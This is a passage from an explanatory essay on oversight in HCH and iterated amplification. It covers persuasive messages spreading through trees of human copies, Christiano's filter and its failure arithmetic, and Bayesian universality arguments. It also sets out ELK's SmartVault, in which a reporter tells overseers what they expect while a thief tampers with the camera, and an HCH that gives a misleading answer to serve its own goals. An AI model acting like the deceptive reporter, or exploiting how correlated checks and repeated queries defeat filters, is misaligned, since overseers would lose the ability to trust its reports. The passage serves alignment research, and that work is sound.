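or about 10sq while q is small. So the message spreads if readers repeat it more than one time in ten. Say one person in a million at the bottom writes it unprompted. If s is 1/20, the share halves at each level and the message dies out. If s is 1/5, the share doubles at each level at first. Twenty levels up, about half of the answers contain the message, and the share eventually settles at about 84%, although people reject the message four times out of five.

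A large tree would also produce many variants of the message, and the ones people repeat most often would tend to reach the top, even if nobody intends it. The critic expects even well-meaning copies to keep some ordinary bad habits, such as leaving out evidence against their own answers, and answers with hidden weaknesses are more likely to get passed on.

*The Selfish Machine* suggests a possible reply. Dan Hendrycks argues that AI systems will evolve by natural selection and so acquire drives such as self-preservation. *The Selfish Machine* responds that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents direct more of it. The paper is about AI systems in general, but people in HCH also choose what to pass on and can try to choose what is true.

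That helps only if they can tell. Experiments would make this easier, because a false claim is less likely to survive if people can test it. The critic would be much more optimistic about an HCH that could run experiments. The critic also thinks that people who knew about the selection would watch for it, but distrusts this thought. Most people probably believe that an organisation of copies of themselves would avoid the usual problems, and most of them are probably wrong.

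### Patterns that reinforce themselves

Mathematicians call a set of states an *attractor* if a system that gets close to it tends to stay there. In HCH, an attractor would be a kind of message that leads its reader to write another of the same kind. For example, very sad messages might make people write very sad replies.

A strong attractor also corrects errors, so a message that departs slightly from the pattern leads to one that departs less. A bizarre string of symbols that forces people to copy it is therefore an unlikely attractor, because one copying mistake could break it. More likely attractors are exaggerated versions of ordinary behaviour, such as a particular way of framing a problem, a joke too good not to share or a seductive conspiracy theory.

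These patterns make answers worse, even when they aren't malicious, because what makes them persist has little to do with good reasoning. The danger is greatest when H deliberately tries to change H's own mind. If H asks thousands of copies for arguments that might overturn H's whole philosophical outlook, H will get the arguments H finds most persuasive, and only some of them will be sound.

Defenders can answer that human research has the same weakness. Scientists also pass ideas from one day to the next and can get stuck. If HCH would fall into a bad pattern while working on AI alignment, perhaps the researchers it imitates would too. The comparison is imperfect because colleagues have different blind spots and a person's memory carries far more than a short message. H could be a team of people who disagree, with weeks instead of minutes for each question. But this would make H harder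 to imitate, and a trained model might add bad patterns of its own.

### Questions that turn people against the task

An *adversarial question* changes the reader's goals so much that they stop answering in good faith. Ideological arguments have had this effect on many people, though usually at book length. In a stranger case, a copy of H runs a powerful theorem prover and gets back a valid proof that somebody will torture simulations of H unless H gives a certain reply.

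Nobody has come across a convincing threat of this kind, but HCH would explore far more arguments than people ever have. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ ways to fill 280 characters with letters and spaces, and nobody knows whether some of them would have a drastic effect on a reader. Christiano asks how hard it is to find a bad input rather than how common bad inputs are. If finding one is exponentially difficult, HCH won't encounter one in practice unless something in the tree can search that well.

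H could follow rules against running open-ended searches and answering questions about politics or threats. Messages could also be kept very short. Christiano has suggested that they are guaranteed to be safe only up to about six common words. Both measures make HCH less useful. For instance, an HCH that declined political questions couldn't help with moral or social progress. A slightly longer limit may not give much protection, since a message can persuade its reader gradually by prompting a question whose answer continues the persuasion.

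These defences assume that HCH answers the question unless something has corrupted it. But Collman regards HCH as an agent that does whatever H would do with the same resources, as in his earlier example of the cancer cure. In a more extreme case, H knows that replying "42" will save the world and that any other reply will doom it. If someone then asks for the capital of France, an HCH aligned with H's values will reply "42" to save the world, and so fail at the task.

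More generally, someone who is honest in ordinary life might mislead people if they had enough power to prevent a catastrophe, so good values don't guarantee honest answers. One defender wanted a more obedient HCH that sticks to its task, at least until it has helped design something better. Collman replied that the argument for trusting HCH is that it imitates H. A version that departs from H whenever H would abandon the task needs a different argument, and he hadn't seen one.

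Any system in which HCH checks itself may fail to catch misleading answers. If H would consider such an answer justified, a copy of H who checks it might approve it for the same reason.

### Failures that come at random

The simplest threat is that each copy has a small probability of going wrong, whatever the question. If this probability is one in a million, the earlier tree of 1,111,111 people has about a 67% chance of containing at least one failure.

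In 2016 Christiano suggested that three copies could each propose an answer and then vote on the proposals. This is harder than voting on moves in the Towers of Hanoi, because an open-ended question may have many good answers. Suppose there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks among them at random. If copies with good answers can't recognise each other's answers as good, voting can't reduce the chance of a bad result below 1%. Voting works much better for a yes-or-no question, such as whether a given answer has a flaw.

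Shah asked where random failures would come from, since it seems more natural for a particular input to cause a failure. A trained model could fail in both ways, and a method that fixes one kind of failure may not help with the other.

### Christiano's filter

In 2019 Christiano proposed using HCH to look for harmful reasoning in its own work. *Filtered HCH* handles a question as follows:

1. A person answers the question with the help of copies, whose own answers have already passed through the filter. The system keeps a transcript of every question, subquestion and answer.
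2. Filtered HCH looks for the best argument that the transcript is problematic.
3. Filtered HCH then decides whether, in light of this argument, to treat the transcript as problematic.
4. The system repeats the check until it has three verdicts. If most of them find a problem, it withholds the answer and returns a special symbol.

If the answer contained the urgent message about X, the argument in step 2 might be that X is irrelevant to the question and that hundreds of copies repeated the claim without testing it. Those copies trusted the replies they received, whereas the filter treats the whole transcript as suspect.

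Suppose a computation with a budget of n goes wrong with probability ε, and a check needs a budget of kn. If the risk grows in proportion to the budget, each check goes wrong with probability kε. A majority of three is wrong if exactly two checks go wrong, which can happen in three ways, or if all three do. If the checks fail independently, the probability is

3(kε)²(1 − kε) + (kε)³ ≈ 3(kε)².

This is less than ε only if 3k²ε is less than 1.

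| Failure rate ε | k | Chance that one check is wrong | Chance that the majority is wrong | Compared with ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 3 in 10 billion | about 3,300 times lower |
| 1 in a million | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 3 in 100 million | about 33 times lower |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 1 in 100 | 3 in 10,000 | 3 times higher |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 1 in 10 | 3 in 100 | 3 times higher |

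A harmful answer gets out only if the original computation fails as well. If that failure were also independent of the others, the chance would be 3 in 10¹⁶ with the numbers in the top row. But whatever corrupts an answer may well affect the people who check it, so the chance of a wrong verdict is the more cautious figure to compare with ε.

The filter could keep failures from accumulating in a deep tree. A person who relies on ten subanswers, each with a failure rate of one in a million, will get a bad one about once in 100,000 questions. With k = 10, each check of that person's answer then fails one time in 10,000, and the majority is wrong about 3 times in 100 million. This is lower than the failure rate of the original subanswers, so the next level receives more reliable ones.

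An answer with three checks takes 1 + 3k times the original budget, or 31 times if k is 10. If the checks at each level also had to cover all the checks below them, six levels would take nearly 900 million times the original budget.

### When the checks fail together

The calculation assumes that the checks are independent. Three identical checks by the same person may be no better than one, as with voting on answers, so the checks would have to start from different questions or look for different kinds of problem.

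Even a little correlation removes most of the benefit. Suppose that, in the top row of the table, one failure in a hundred comes from a weakness that all three checks share. They fail together with probability 1 in 10 million, over 300 times the figure for independent failures. Using five checks would reduce the chance of an independent majority failure to about 1 in 10¹⁴, but it would not make the shared failure less likely.

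Adversarial questions are worse still, because they can make failure the normal result. If a transcript fools each check 90% of the time, a majority of three will be wrong 97% of the time. Repeating a question after the filter has withheld an answer is also risky, because anyone who keeps trying until an answer gets through is searching for one that can fool the filter.

Safety measures on ordinary AI systems raise the same issue. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines whether current safety techniques fail independently or for shared reasons. It regards approaches that differ substantially from today's most influential techniques as promising additions to a layered defence. By that standard, three groups of copies of H are a poor set of layers because they all consist of the same person.

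In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Adam Kalai describes a method that combines several AI models and sometimes declines to answer. The method can tolerate an adversary who controls fewer than half of the models. Its guarantees depend on how much the good models overlap in the outputs to which they assign high probability, and Kalai says finding good models is a separate problem. HCH has plenty of overlap because everyone in it is H, but for the same reason, a question that corrupts one check may corrupt most of them.

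### The filter as a sanity check

Hayes explains the idea with a parable in *Universality and the "Filter"* (2021). An HCH team with an excellent record of improving social welfare proposes turning everyone's skin blue, because this scores higher on the team's measures than any of its earlier proposals. A human council guesses that the aim is to end inequality based on skin colour, and approves. The treatment makes some people ill and destroys customs that matter to many others, and a third of the world's people have blue skin before anyone stops the project.

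In another version of the story, a filter first looks for the most useful ways to check whether the plan is bad, then applies them. It consults health data and literature, which the team's measures leave out, and the team stops at the fourth person. Hayes compares the filter to the agencies that test new medicines, but admits that nobody has yet defined what makes a method "useful" or a result "problematic".

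The parable is about a measure that leaves out things people care about. Harmful reasoning inside HCH is a harder case, because it might influence the checkers too. The team in the story also stops as soon as it hears the warning, which a group pursuing its own aims might not do.

A commenter asked why a filter would be better than telling the people in charge to be cautious, and whether it would require a lot of resources. One advantage is that a filter can examine the whole transcript, while a cautious person inside the tree sees only a small part. The commenter also asked what one would observe if the filter dominated HCH. Nobody has proposed a concrete test for this.

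### Why the filter has to know more than what it checks

Like the overseer that can't spot plagiarism, a less informed filter could miss the crucial fact, such as an unpublished cipher flaw that makes a hidden backdoor possible.

Christiano hopes that any reasoning that tries to get past the filter "knows" why its trick should work. If filtered HCH is universal for computations of that size, it also "knows" why the trick should work and can use that knowledge in step 2. This helps explain why *Towards formalizing universality* links the alignment of iterated amplification, as well as its competitiveness, to whether HCH is universal.

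But a message that has survived selection may not itself contain any knowledge. Like the lookup table discussed earlier, it may be the output of a process that did all the computation. Examining the message alone might then reveal nothing, so the filter would have to dominate the whole selection process in the tree.

The filter is also a tree of people, larger than the tree it checks, so it has at least as much room for harmful reasoning, and a still larger filter would have the same problem. This may be acceptable for random failures, as long as 3k²ε stays below 1. For questions that reliably cause failures, Christiano hopes to use the fact that the individual people are trustworthy. Harmful reasoning would then need many people working together, and a filter too small to contain such reasoning might still recognise part of it.

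Suppose a harmful scheme needs a budget of at least 1,000, and the filter has a budget of 900. If k is 10, the filter can dominate only computations with a budget of up to 90. So the plan works only if some part of the scheme with a budget of 90 or less is enough to reveal the whole scheme.

Shah found this part of the proposal hard to follow and wanted a concrete example of how harmful reasoning could arise when each person sees only safe inputs. Yudkowsky had earlier suggested that a huge number of people might unknowingly carry out the steps of a search for whatever wins their approval. Each step might be harmless arithmetic, and it isn't clear that a filter would find anything wrong in a part of the search with a budget of 90.

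## Four kinds of reasoning a Bayesian would have to match

The filter, like the other proposed uses of HCH, depends on HCH knowing at least as much as the computation it faces. The last part of *Towards formalizing universality* is Christiano's attempt to explain why this might be possible. He considers a computation C that works in two steps:

1. C searches through programs until it finds one, f, that predicts the answers to a large set of old questions well.
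2. C runs f on new questions.

The photograph classifier described earlier works like this, and so does most machine learning. As in the classifier example, HCH's beliefs have to include all of f's conclusions, even the intermediate ones that f never outputs.

The argument claims that a careful Bayesian who saw the same old questions and answers as C could dominate C, and that HCH could act as that Bayesian. The first claim is about which hypotheses the evidence favours, and it would be interesting even without HCH. The second is about whether a tree of people with 15 minutes each could find those hypotheses and weigh them sensibly. If the first claim is false, HCH would need a better way of learning from data than Bayes' rule, and it is hard to say what that would be. If only the second is false, developers might still be able to build the Bayesian out of something other than people.

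Most of Christiano's reasoning supports the first claim. He looks at three kinds of program that the search might find, and then at what happens if f designs a new program.

### What a track record can teach

Matching f's predictions is the easier part of the task. Suppose we score a forecaster by *log loss*, which adds log₂(1/p) bits each time an event to which the forecaster gave probability p happens. A probability of 0.5 adds one bit, 0.9 adds about 0.15 and 0.1 adds about 3.3, so confident mistakes add a lot to the total. A Bayesian can forecast by averaging the predictions of many hypotheses, weighting each by its current probability. Sterkenburg (2026) proves in *Solomonoff Induction* that this Bayesian's total loss never exceeds that of any hypothesis in the mixture by more than log₂(1/w) bits, where w is the hypothesis's prior probability.

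The proof is that the mixture gives the observed answers at least w times the probability that the hypothesis gives them, so its loss is larger by at most log₂(1/w). A hypothesis that takes 40 bits to state has a prior of about 2⁻⁴⁰, so the Bayesian's total loss exceeds that hypothesis's by at most about 40 bits. This bound holds for any number of questions and any answers.

But the mixture has to include the hypothesis, and no computable forecaster can learn every pattern that a computer could generate. Sterkenburg gives a short version of the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument for this. Given any program that forecasts a sequence of 0s and 1s, a computer can work out the program's forecast at each step and make the next digit one to which the program gave a probability of at most 1/2. The program never learns to predict the resulting sequence. So the Bayesian needs a pool of hypotheses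 that extends as far as C's search does, for much the same reason that A[C] needs more resources when C is more complex.

The theorem covers only predictions that somebody eventually scores. Christiano lets a universal reasoner use an unexplained method for such predictions just because it works. The reasoner has an extra obligation if the method also reflects facts that nobody can check against the old answers.

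Suppose a mathematician's intuitions about theorems have been right whenever someone has found a proof, and the same intuitions suggest facts that no one can prove. A Bayesian can compare the hypothesis that the intuitions are right with the hypothesis that they are right only in the cases we can check. Both fit the record perfectly, but the second has to state an exception, and if that takes five more bits, the first is 32 times as probable. Much of the argument about unfamiliar methods relies on a similar preference for the explanation with fewer conditions.

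### Deduction

In the simplest case, f reasons much as a person would. It starts from a set of axioms and the facts given with the question, makes a short series of deductions, and gives an answer consistent with those deductions. Christiano's examples of axioms are the rules of poker and the claim that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying.

Suppose the question is whether Alice will win a hand of poker. She has two queens, and Bob's eye twitched as he told her that he had three kings. From this, f deduces that Bob is probably lying, that his hand is probably weak and that Alice will probably win. It outputs only the last conclusion, but we can ascribe all three to C as beliefs.

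HCH can arrive at the same beliefs if it can see the old questions and answers:

1. Copies follow f's deductions on each old question and work out how probable the axioms made the correct answer.
2. If the axioms made the answers much more probable than rival hypotheses do, Bayes' rule implies that the axioms are likely to be true.
3. On a new question, the copies follow the deductions again and reach everything that f concluded, including that Bob is probably lying.

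Step 2 is also how we would come to trust the axioms ourselves, so HCH has captured our whole reason for believing C.

To see how much evidence this takes, suppose that the axioms take 40 bits to state and the questions have yes-or-no answers. On each question, the axioms give one answer a probability of 0.9, and that answer is right 90% of the time. The rival hypothesis, that the answers are like coin tosses, takes almost no bits to state and loses one bit on every question. The axioms lose 0.15 bits when the more probable answer is right and 3.3 bits when it is wrong, an average of 0.47. They therefore gain about 0.53 bits per question over the rival, which offsets the 40 bits needed to state them after about 76 questions.

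The odds shift quickly around that point. After 50 questions, with 45 right, the odds still favour the coin hypothesis by about 11,000 to 1. After 100 questions, with 90 right, they favour the axioms by about 8,800 to 1.

The 40-bit penalty protects the Bayesian from trusting a program that was right by luck. There are about 1.1 trillion strings of 40 bits. If each were a program that guessed at random, we would expect about one of them to answer the first 40 questions correctly. C found f by searching, so someone who ignored the size of the search would trust f too soon.

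For deduction, the second claim seems about as plausible as the first. Log losses add up across questions, so a separate copy can handle each old question while others add the results in groups of ten. No copy has to see more than one question or ten numbers. Finding the right axioms among a trillion candidates is harder, but in the idealised version HCH receives the best possible advice, which could be the axioms themselves. In the practical version, HCH may be able to read them off C. People would also have to judge the axioms' prior plausibility, which is easier for a claim about twitching eyes than for one that uses concepts nobody has. If f's axioms used such concepts, HCH would first have to work out what they were about, as it does when f is a simulation.

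### Modelling

f might answer questions by simulating the world. It sets up the relevant physical situation, uses a model M of how things change to work out a later state, and uses that state to answer the question. HCH can test M in the same way as the axioms, by checking how probable M makes the old answers. If M does well, HCH can use it to calculate physical states for itself. The strategies for simulating a Turing machine described earlier would let copies do this in small pieces, though it would take an enormous number of calls unless they could consult C's own record of the simulation.

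HCH would then know the physical state of the world but perhaps little about what was happening in it. The extreme case is the simulated room with Alice and Bob inside. If C counts as knowing that Alice is angry, HCH has to know this too, from only a list of the atoms' positions and velocities.

HCH needs a bridging hypothesis, which is a guess about how the quantities inside a computation correspond to facts in the world. Similarly, a robot can't use a theory about blocks on a table to predict its camera's picture without a rule for which arrangements of blocks produce which pixels. A Bayesian can treat such a rule like any other hypothesis, with a prior and a likelihood.

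A bridging hypothesis can gain support by explaining facts people have already recorded. Suppose the old data include a transcript of what Alice said, and a bridging hypothesis identifies certain atoms as her throat and translates their vibrations into words. If each word could equally well have been any of 1,000, the hypothesis gains about 10 bits for each word it gets right. After 30 correct words, it has gained about 300 bits, more than enough to offset the 250 bits it might take to state. A hypothesis that picked out the atoms of a chair leg instead would produce only noise.

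This doesn't work for anger if nobody recorded how Alice felt. But the Bayesian can also use general knowledge about people, such as that people are often angry just after being insulted, that anger usually fades, and that sleeping people don't shout. If a hypothesis about which patterns in Alice's brain are anger gives results that fit this knowledge, that is evidence for the hypothesis.

Christiano hopes that finding a bridging hypothesis isn't much harder than finding M. C chose f because it correctly answered questions about people or other large objects, so f must already have some way of getting from atoms to answers. For instance, if it predicted whether Alice or Bob would leave first, it must be able to find Alice and Bob among the atoms. HCH could start with that part of f and extend it. The extension might be large, because f can predict who will leave first by simulating their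 brains, without recognising anger.

The rule that an ascription must not itself do the difficult computation may help here. If recognising anger among the atoms takes an enormous search, it is less reasonable to say that C knew Alice was angry, and HCH has less to match. If the search is easy, HCH has a good chance of doing it. The problem remains only when an ascription seems reasonable to us but the bridging hypothesis is too hard for people to find.

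### Reasoning that no person would use

People already use deduction and simulation, but other methods may work well without resembling anything people do. *Towards formalizing universality* describes one in detail. The program f always answers the same kind of question, such as whether the stock market will rise today, by filling in a square table of numbers, or *matrix*, called A.

Row i and column i of A both stand for the same property of the world, X(i), which equals 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The numbering starts at 0, and X(0) is the property that f has to forecast. The entry in row i and column j, A(i, j), stands for E[X(i)X(j)], the probability that X(i) and X(j) are both true. When i and j are the same, this is the probability of X(i), so f's forecast is A(0, 0).

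f chooses the numbers by the following rules:

- If the context implies that X(i) is true, then A(i, j) = A(j, j) for every j.
- If X(i) and X(j) together imply X(k), then A(i, j) ≤ A(i, k).
- A must be *positive semidefinite*. This means that for any constants a, b and so on, the expected value of (aX(0) + bX(1) + …)², calculated from the entries of A, is never negative.
- Among all the matrices that meet these constraints, f chooses the one whose *determinant* has the largest logarithm. The determinant is a single number calculated from the whole matrix.

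Anyone who opened the program would find the rules for the numbers, but no labels to explain what the rows stood for.

For a small example, suppose a storm is approaching a city on a Tuesday. X(0) is that the market rises today, X(1) is that today is Tuesday, and X(2) is that the market opens at all. X(1) is certain and X(2) has a probability of 0.4. The market can't rise unless it opens, so X(0) implies X(2). If p is the unknown probability that the market rises, the constraints give this matrix:

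| | X(0): market rises | X(1): Tuesday | X(2): market opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| X(0): market rises | p | p | p |
| X(1): Tuesday | p | 1 | 0.4 |
| X(2): market opens | p | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Its determinant is

p(0.4 − p)(0.6).

This is 0 when p is 0 or 0.4, and 0.018 when p is 0.1 or 0.3. It is largest, at 0.024, when p is 0.2, so f forecasts a 20% chance that the market will rise. This is sensible, because the market has a 40% chance of opening, and f in effect gives it a 50% chance of rising if it opens. Many people would give the same answer without calculating a determinant.

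With 1,000 properties, the matrix would have 500,500 different entries, and f would output only one of them. We can ascribe the others to C as beliefs too. Since f predicts well, we would expect those entries to contain a lot of information about the world, which HCH has to recover.

Barak's *Bayesianism, frequentism, and the planted clique* discusses real algorithms that we can interpret in a similar way to this example. A network of points might contain a hidden group whose members all connect to one another. The network determines whether point 17 belongs to the group, but finding the group may take far too long. A reasoner with limited time could use the group's share of all the points as its first estimate for point 17, then raise the estimate a little if the point has more connections than average. If points 17 and 27 don't connect, they can't both belong, so the estimate for the pair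 has to be 0. *Sum-of-squares* algorithms can give estimates like these. As in Christiano's example, they require that the estimate of a square is never negative.

Such estimates behave only partly like probabilities. When someone tosses three coins, at least two must match, so the three pairs' chances of differing can average at most two-thirds. Yet a positive semidefinite matrix can give each coin a 50% chance of heads and each pair a 15% chance of two heads, which implies that each pair has a 70% chance of differing. Barak also points out that an algorithm may give estimates for a hidden group that doesn't exist, which he compares to estimating the probability that a unicorn has blue eyes.

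*New report* (2014), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduces Christiano's earlier method for assigning probabilities to logical statements. The method relaxes the usual requirement of logical consistency, because a reasoner with limited time can't meet it. If f's beliefs are of this kind, HCH has to work out what the entries in the matrix refer to and how far to trust them. It can't just copy them as though each were a correct probability.

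### Two explanations for the price of one

People can give a rough argument for why f's rule works. A matrix with a larger determinant generally leaves more uncertain, so choosing the one with the largest determinant means assuming as little as possible beyond the constraints. But Christiano doesn't think that a universal reasoner can rely on arguments like this. Finding such an argument is a separate problem from finding f and may be much harder. An argument that people can understand might also be much longer than f, and some methods may work well without any clean argument for them. So HCH has to learn from f's success alone that the matrix describes the world.

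We sometimes learn this way ourselves. Suppose someone finds an old notebook full of unlabelled columns of numbers. One column matches the times of past high tides, and the others have the patterns we would expect of low tides and the phases of the moon. The notebook could be a tide table, which would explain both the accurate column and the patterns in the others. Those patterns could also be a coincidence, but the tide table explanation would lead us to start trusting the columns we had no way to check.

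A Bayesian who studied f would begin with the hypothesis that f's predictions are good. This hypothesis explains the old answers very well, but it has a low prior because stating it requires stating f with all its constraints. At 0.53 bits per question, a hypothesis that took a million bits to state would need about 1.9 million questions to overtake the coin hypothesis. So the Bayesian has a reason to look for a simpler explanation.

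Suppose the Bayesian tries a bridging hypothesis in which row 0 stands for the market rising, row 2 for the market opening, and so on. Many of f's constraints then follow from facts the Bayesian already knows. For example, A(0, 2) equals A(0, 0) because a market can't rise without opening. Saying what the rows stand for may therefore take fewer bits than listing the constraints one by one.

This leaves at least two ways to explain why f works:

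(a) If we take the constraints that the bridging hypothesis implies and choose the matrix with the largest determinant, we get good predictions.

(b) In the real world, the properties X(i) tend to follow positive semidefinite matrices with large determinants.

Under explanation (a), the Bayesian has to accept one claim about why f's constraints look like facts about the market and another about why its forecasts are accurate. Explanation (b) accounts for both with a single claim about the world. The constraints hold because they are true of the market, and choosing the largest determinant works because the market tends to be like that. Christiano calls this a "2-for-1" and hopes it makes (b) simpler than two separate claims. If it saved 20 bits, (b) would start out about a million times as probable as (a), and would stay that far ahead as long as both predicted the same answers.

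The choice matters because f has beliefs besides its forecast. A Bayesian who accepts (a) has learned to trust A(0, 0) but has no particular reason to trust the other 500,499 entries. A Bayesian who accepts (b) treats every entry as information about the world, including, in the small example, the 20% chance that the market opens but doesn't rise.

Christiano hopes that (b) is simpler exactly when we would believe, after careful thought, that the matrix captures reality. If we would be unsure, the Bayesian should ideally divide its confidence between the explanations. He describes the discussion as speculative, but it matched his intuitions about how a sensible Bayesian would reason and made him a lot more optimistic that a careful Bayesian could dominate C.

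It is harder to say whether HCH could act as this Bayesian. Once someone has proposed meanings for the rows, the work of checking them is easy to divide, because each copy can check whether one constraint would be true under those meanings. But someone still has to think of the meanings. As with the simulated room, Christiano hopes that this search isn't much harder than the search for f. People would also have to judge whether (a) or (b) is the simpler claim, and they couldn't do that just by counting words.

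### When f designs its own successor

We can sometimes trust a computation that has no track record. Programmers often trust code they have hardly tested, because they know why it should work, and they run a few tests mainly to catch slips. Christiano gives the example of an automated mathematician that searches for proofs and accepts only those that pass a proof checker. He would expect its results to be correct because of how it works, and would rely on experience only for some of the underlying assumptions.

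Trained agents could also come to work this way. An agent might at first use strategies that did well in training, but later reason its way to better ones and adopt them with little or no testing. HCH couldn't judge the new strategies by their past success.

Suppose C contains a process f that designs a new process, g. Christiano's argument has three steps:

1. We trust g because we trust f, and f has concluded that g will work.
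2. If HCH already dominates f, it knows whatever f knows. So if f's conclusion about g is justified, HCH believes it too and understands the reasons.
3. HCH now has to dominate g. This is the original problem again, but HCH starts with more knowledge, because it has everything that f knew.

Suppose f forecasts the stock market and learns that trading hours will be longer from next month. It designs g, which treats the evening's news as affecting the same day's prices instead of the next day's, but g has no track record under the new hours. If HCH dominates f, HCH still knows about the change and can see why g should work. If f had misread the announcement, HCH could notice that too and give g no special trust.

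Suppose g takes 40 bits to state and is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions. A Bayesian who knew only g's record would again need about 76 questions before preferring g to a coin toss. But if f's reasons narrow the choice to eight equally plausible designs, g takes only 3 bits to state, and about six questions are enough. This fits how programmers treat code they understand, which usually needs only a few tests.

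With the lookup table from *Nuances with ascription universality*, having to consider the system's creator only made HCH's task harder. With f and g, considering the creator may also help, because f contains the reasons that make g understandable. If HCH looked only at g, it might find a rule about evening news but no sign of why anyone would adopt it.

The same steps apply if g then designs another process. They could fail if the original argument for trusting HCH depended on details of what the observer knew. For instance, if the argument worked only for someone who knew little chemistry, it might no longer apply once f had learned some. Christiano thinks a good argument for universality probably wouldn't depend so closely on one observer. A complete argument would have to combine this kind of transferred trust with the statistical reasoning in the other cases, since we usually trust f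 itself because of its track record.

Christiano is tentatively optimistic about agents that design new agents, and much more worried about opaque methods that "just work". When f designs g for good reasons, those reasons are among f's beliefs, so a reasoner that dominates f already has them. An opaque method may have no such reasons behind it. HCH then has to guess, from the record alone, what the method's internal quantities mean and whether the parts that nobody can check are accurate.

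The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano later founded, is stricter about track records in its own research. Its rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour will resemble observed behaviour. By that standard, even a low error on 100 random inputs is no reason to assume that the average error is low, and f's success on old questions would not by itself be a reason to trust its answers to new ones.

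## Gaps in the argument that a Bayesian can dominate

Christiano's argument goes from f's good record on old questions to trust in facts that nobody has checked, a step that ARC's rule forbids. A Bayesian can take that step safely only if several conditions hold. It must be possible to reason sensibly about unfinished calculations. The simplest match between f's internal quantities and the world must be the true one, and finding it can't be much harder than finding f. Methods that work must work for a reason. Finally, there must be no hypothesis that makes good predictions in order to mislead the Bayesian later.

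### Uncertainty about unfinished calculations

Christiano conceded in *Towards formalizing universality* that he had no formal account of Bayesian reasoning that really applied to this setting. The difficulty arises when the Bayesian inspects f. C finds f by a fixed calculation on the old data, so a perfect Bayesian who has seen that data has already worked out f and every number in its matrix. Inspecting f therefore provides no new evidence.

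The 2-for-1 argument treats the contents of f as evidence, so it requires the Bayesian to be surprised that f's constraints match facts about the market. Only a reasoner who can't do every calculation at once could be surprised by this, and Bayes' rule doesn't specify what such a reasoner should believe.

Logical induction, the betting market on mathematical claims, supplies part of what is missing. Suppose a slow program outputs 1 for 90% of its inputs, in no pattern that a fast program could detect. A logical inductor eventually assigns a probability of about 90% to an output of 1, even for inputs on which it hasn't had time to run the program. So a reasoner can learn from experience to have sensible beliefs about calculations it hasn't finished.

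Logical induction helps less with facts that nobody ever checks. Traders are tested when a proof settles the claims they bet on, but no proof will settle whether Alice was angry or what an unlabelled row of f's matrix represents. For claims that are never settled, the theory mainly guarantees that the probabilities end up consistent with one another and that no claim gets a probability of 0 unless something refutes it. A logical inductor could meet these conditions and still favour explanation (a), that f's rule just happens to predict well, over (b), that the world is as the matrix describes. The known algorithm is also far too slow to use.

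The lack of a theory doesn't refute the premise. Mathematicians have often been confident of results that were proved only much later, so people evidently can weigh evidence about calculations. But until somebody describes how they do it, we can't check whether a careful Bayesian would prefer (b), and we have only Christiano's intuition that a sensible one would.

### The diamond and the camera

The simplest match between a model's internal state and people's answers may be the wrong one. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate this with the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. An AI system runs it as follows:

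1. A predictor takes the current camera picture and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards.
2. A search tries many sequences of actions.
3. The system carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people.

Many of the sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might let a thief take the diamond and make the camera keep showing it. The predicted video would then look fine, and people would approve the plan. But to predict that video correctly, the predictor must somehow account for the tampering. So it seems to contain the information that the diamond is gone, and the problem is how to extract it.

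Developers could add a *reporter*, a second output that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They would train it on simple cases, where people can tell what happened, and hope it also answers honestly in harder ones.

Training could produce either of two reporters. The *direct translator* finds whatever represents the diamond in the predictor's state and translates it into words. For example, if the predictor's state records what is at each point in space, the translator searches that record for the diamond. The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted video to infer what a person who saw them would conclude.

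| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | A diamond | "It's there" | "It's there" |
| A thief takes it in full view | An empty pedestal | "It's gone" | "It's gone" |
| A thief takes it and tampers with the camera | A diamond | "It's gone" | "It's there" |

Only the first two kinds of case occur in training, so the two reporters score equally well and the choice between them depends on the prior. Suppose the translator takes 500 bits to state and the simulator only 200, because a system with a detailed model of people already contains most of the simulator. The prior then favours the simulator by 300 bits, however many easy questions are added to training.

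When the people who label the cases make mistakes, the simulator can predict those mistakes, but the translator can only treat them as noise. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, the translator falls about another 114 bits behind the simulator over 10,000 labels.

Christiano and colleagues consider having one person operate the vault and try to fool the others. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer checks flaws 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. If the operator supplies the labels, a reporter that imitates the observer will get this case wrong. A simulator that checks for all 100 flaws will get it right, but it will still miss an attack based on physics that no person understands.

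The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* also describes the idea of rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state. A human simulator can earn this reward without becoming more honest. It can use the state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that would fit the video, then answer as if that situation were the real one.

A defender of the Bayesian argument can reply that HCH is better placed than the reporter. Ordinary training rewards the reporter only for predicting what label a person would give, which the human simulator does correctly. The people in HCH know what a diamond is and that labels can be wrong, and they can ask why the predictor's state has the structure it has. If some quantity in the state stays constant until a thief arrives and then tracks the thief out of the building, the hypothesis that it represents the diamond's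 location explains this. The human simulator ignores the state, so it explains nothing about it. If such regularities outweigh the 300 bits, HCH should favour the translator.

I think this is the right reply when the predictor's state contains something recognisable as a diamond. But a predictor may use quantities that people have no words for. The people would then have to search for the diamond among those quantities, which might take a great deal of computation.

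### What the search for a correspondence costs

Christiano hoped in 2019 that finding the correspondence wouldn't be much harder than finding f. Two years later, he and colleagues gave reasons to doubt this. They assumed that amplification or debate works perfectly, so that people have honest AI assistants who help them do science much faster. Training would still find the predictor by adjusting its weights to fit the data, and there is no particular reason to expect science to reach the same knowledge with the same amount of computation. For example, training a model to predict how proteins fold may take much less computation than training one that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does.

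People could instead adopt the predictor's model of the world, as in imitative generalisation. But the best model may not describe the world in terms of diamonds or robbers, and then people can't use it to say where the diamond is.

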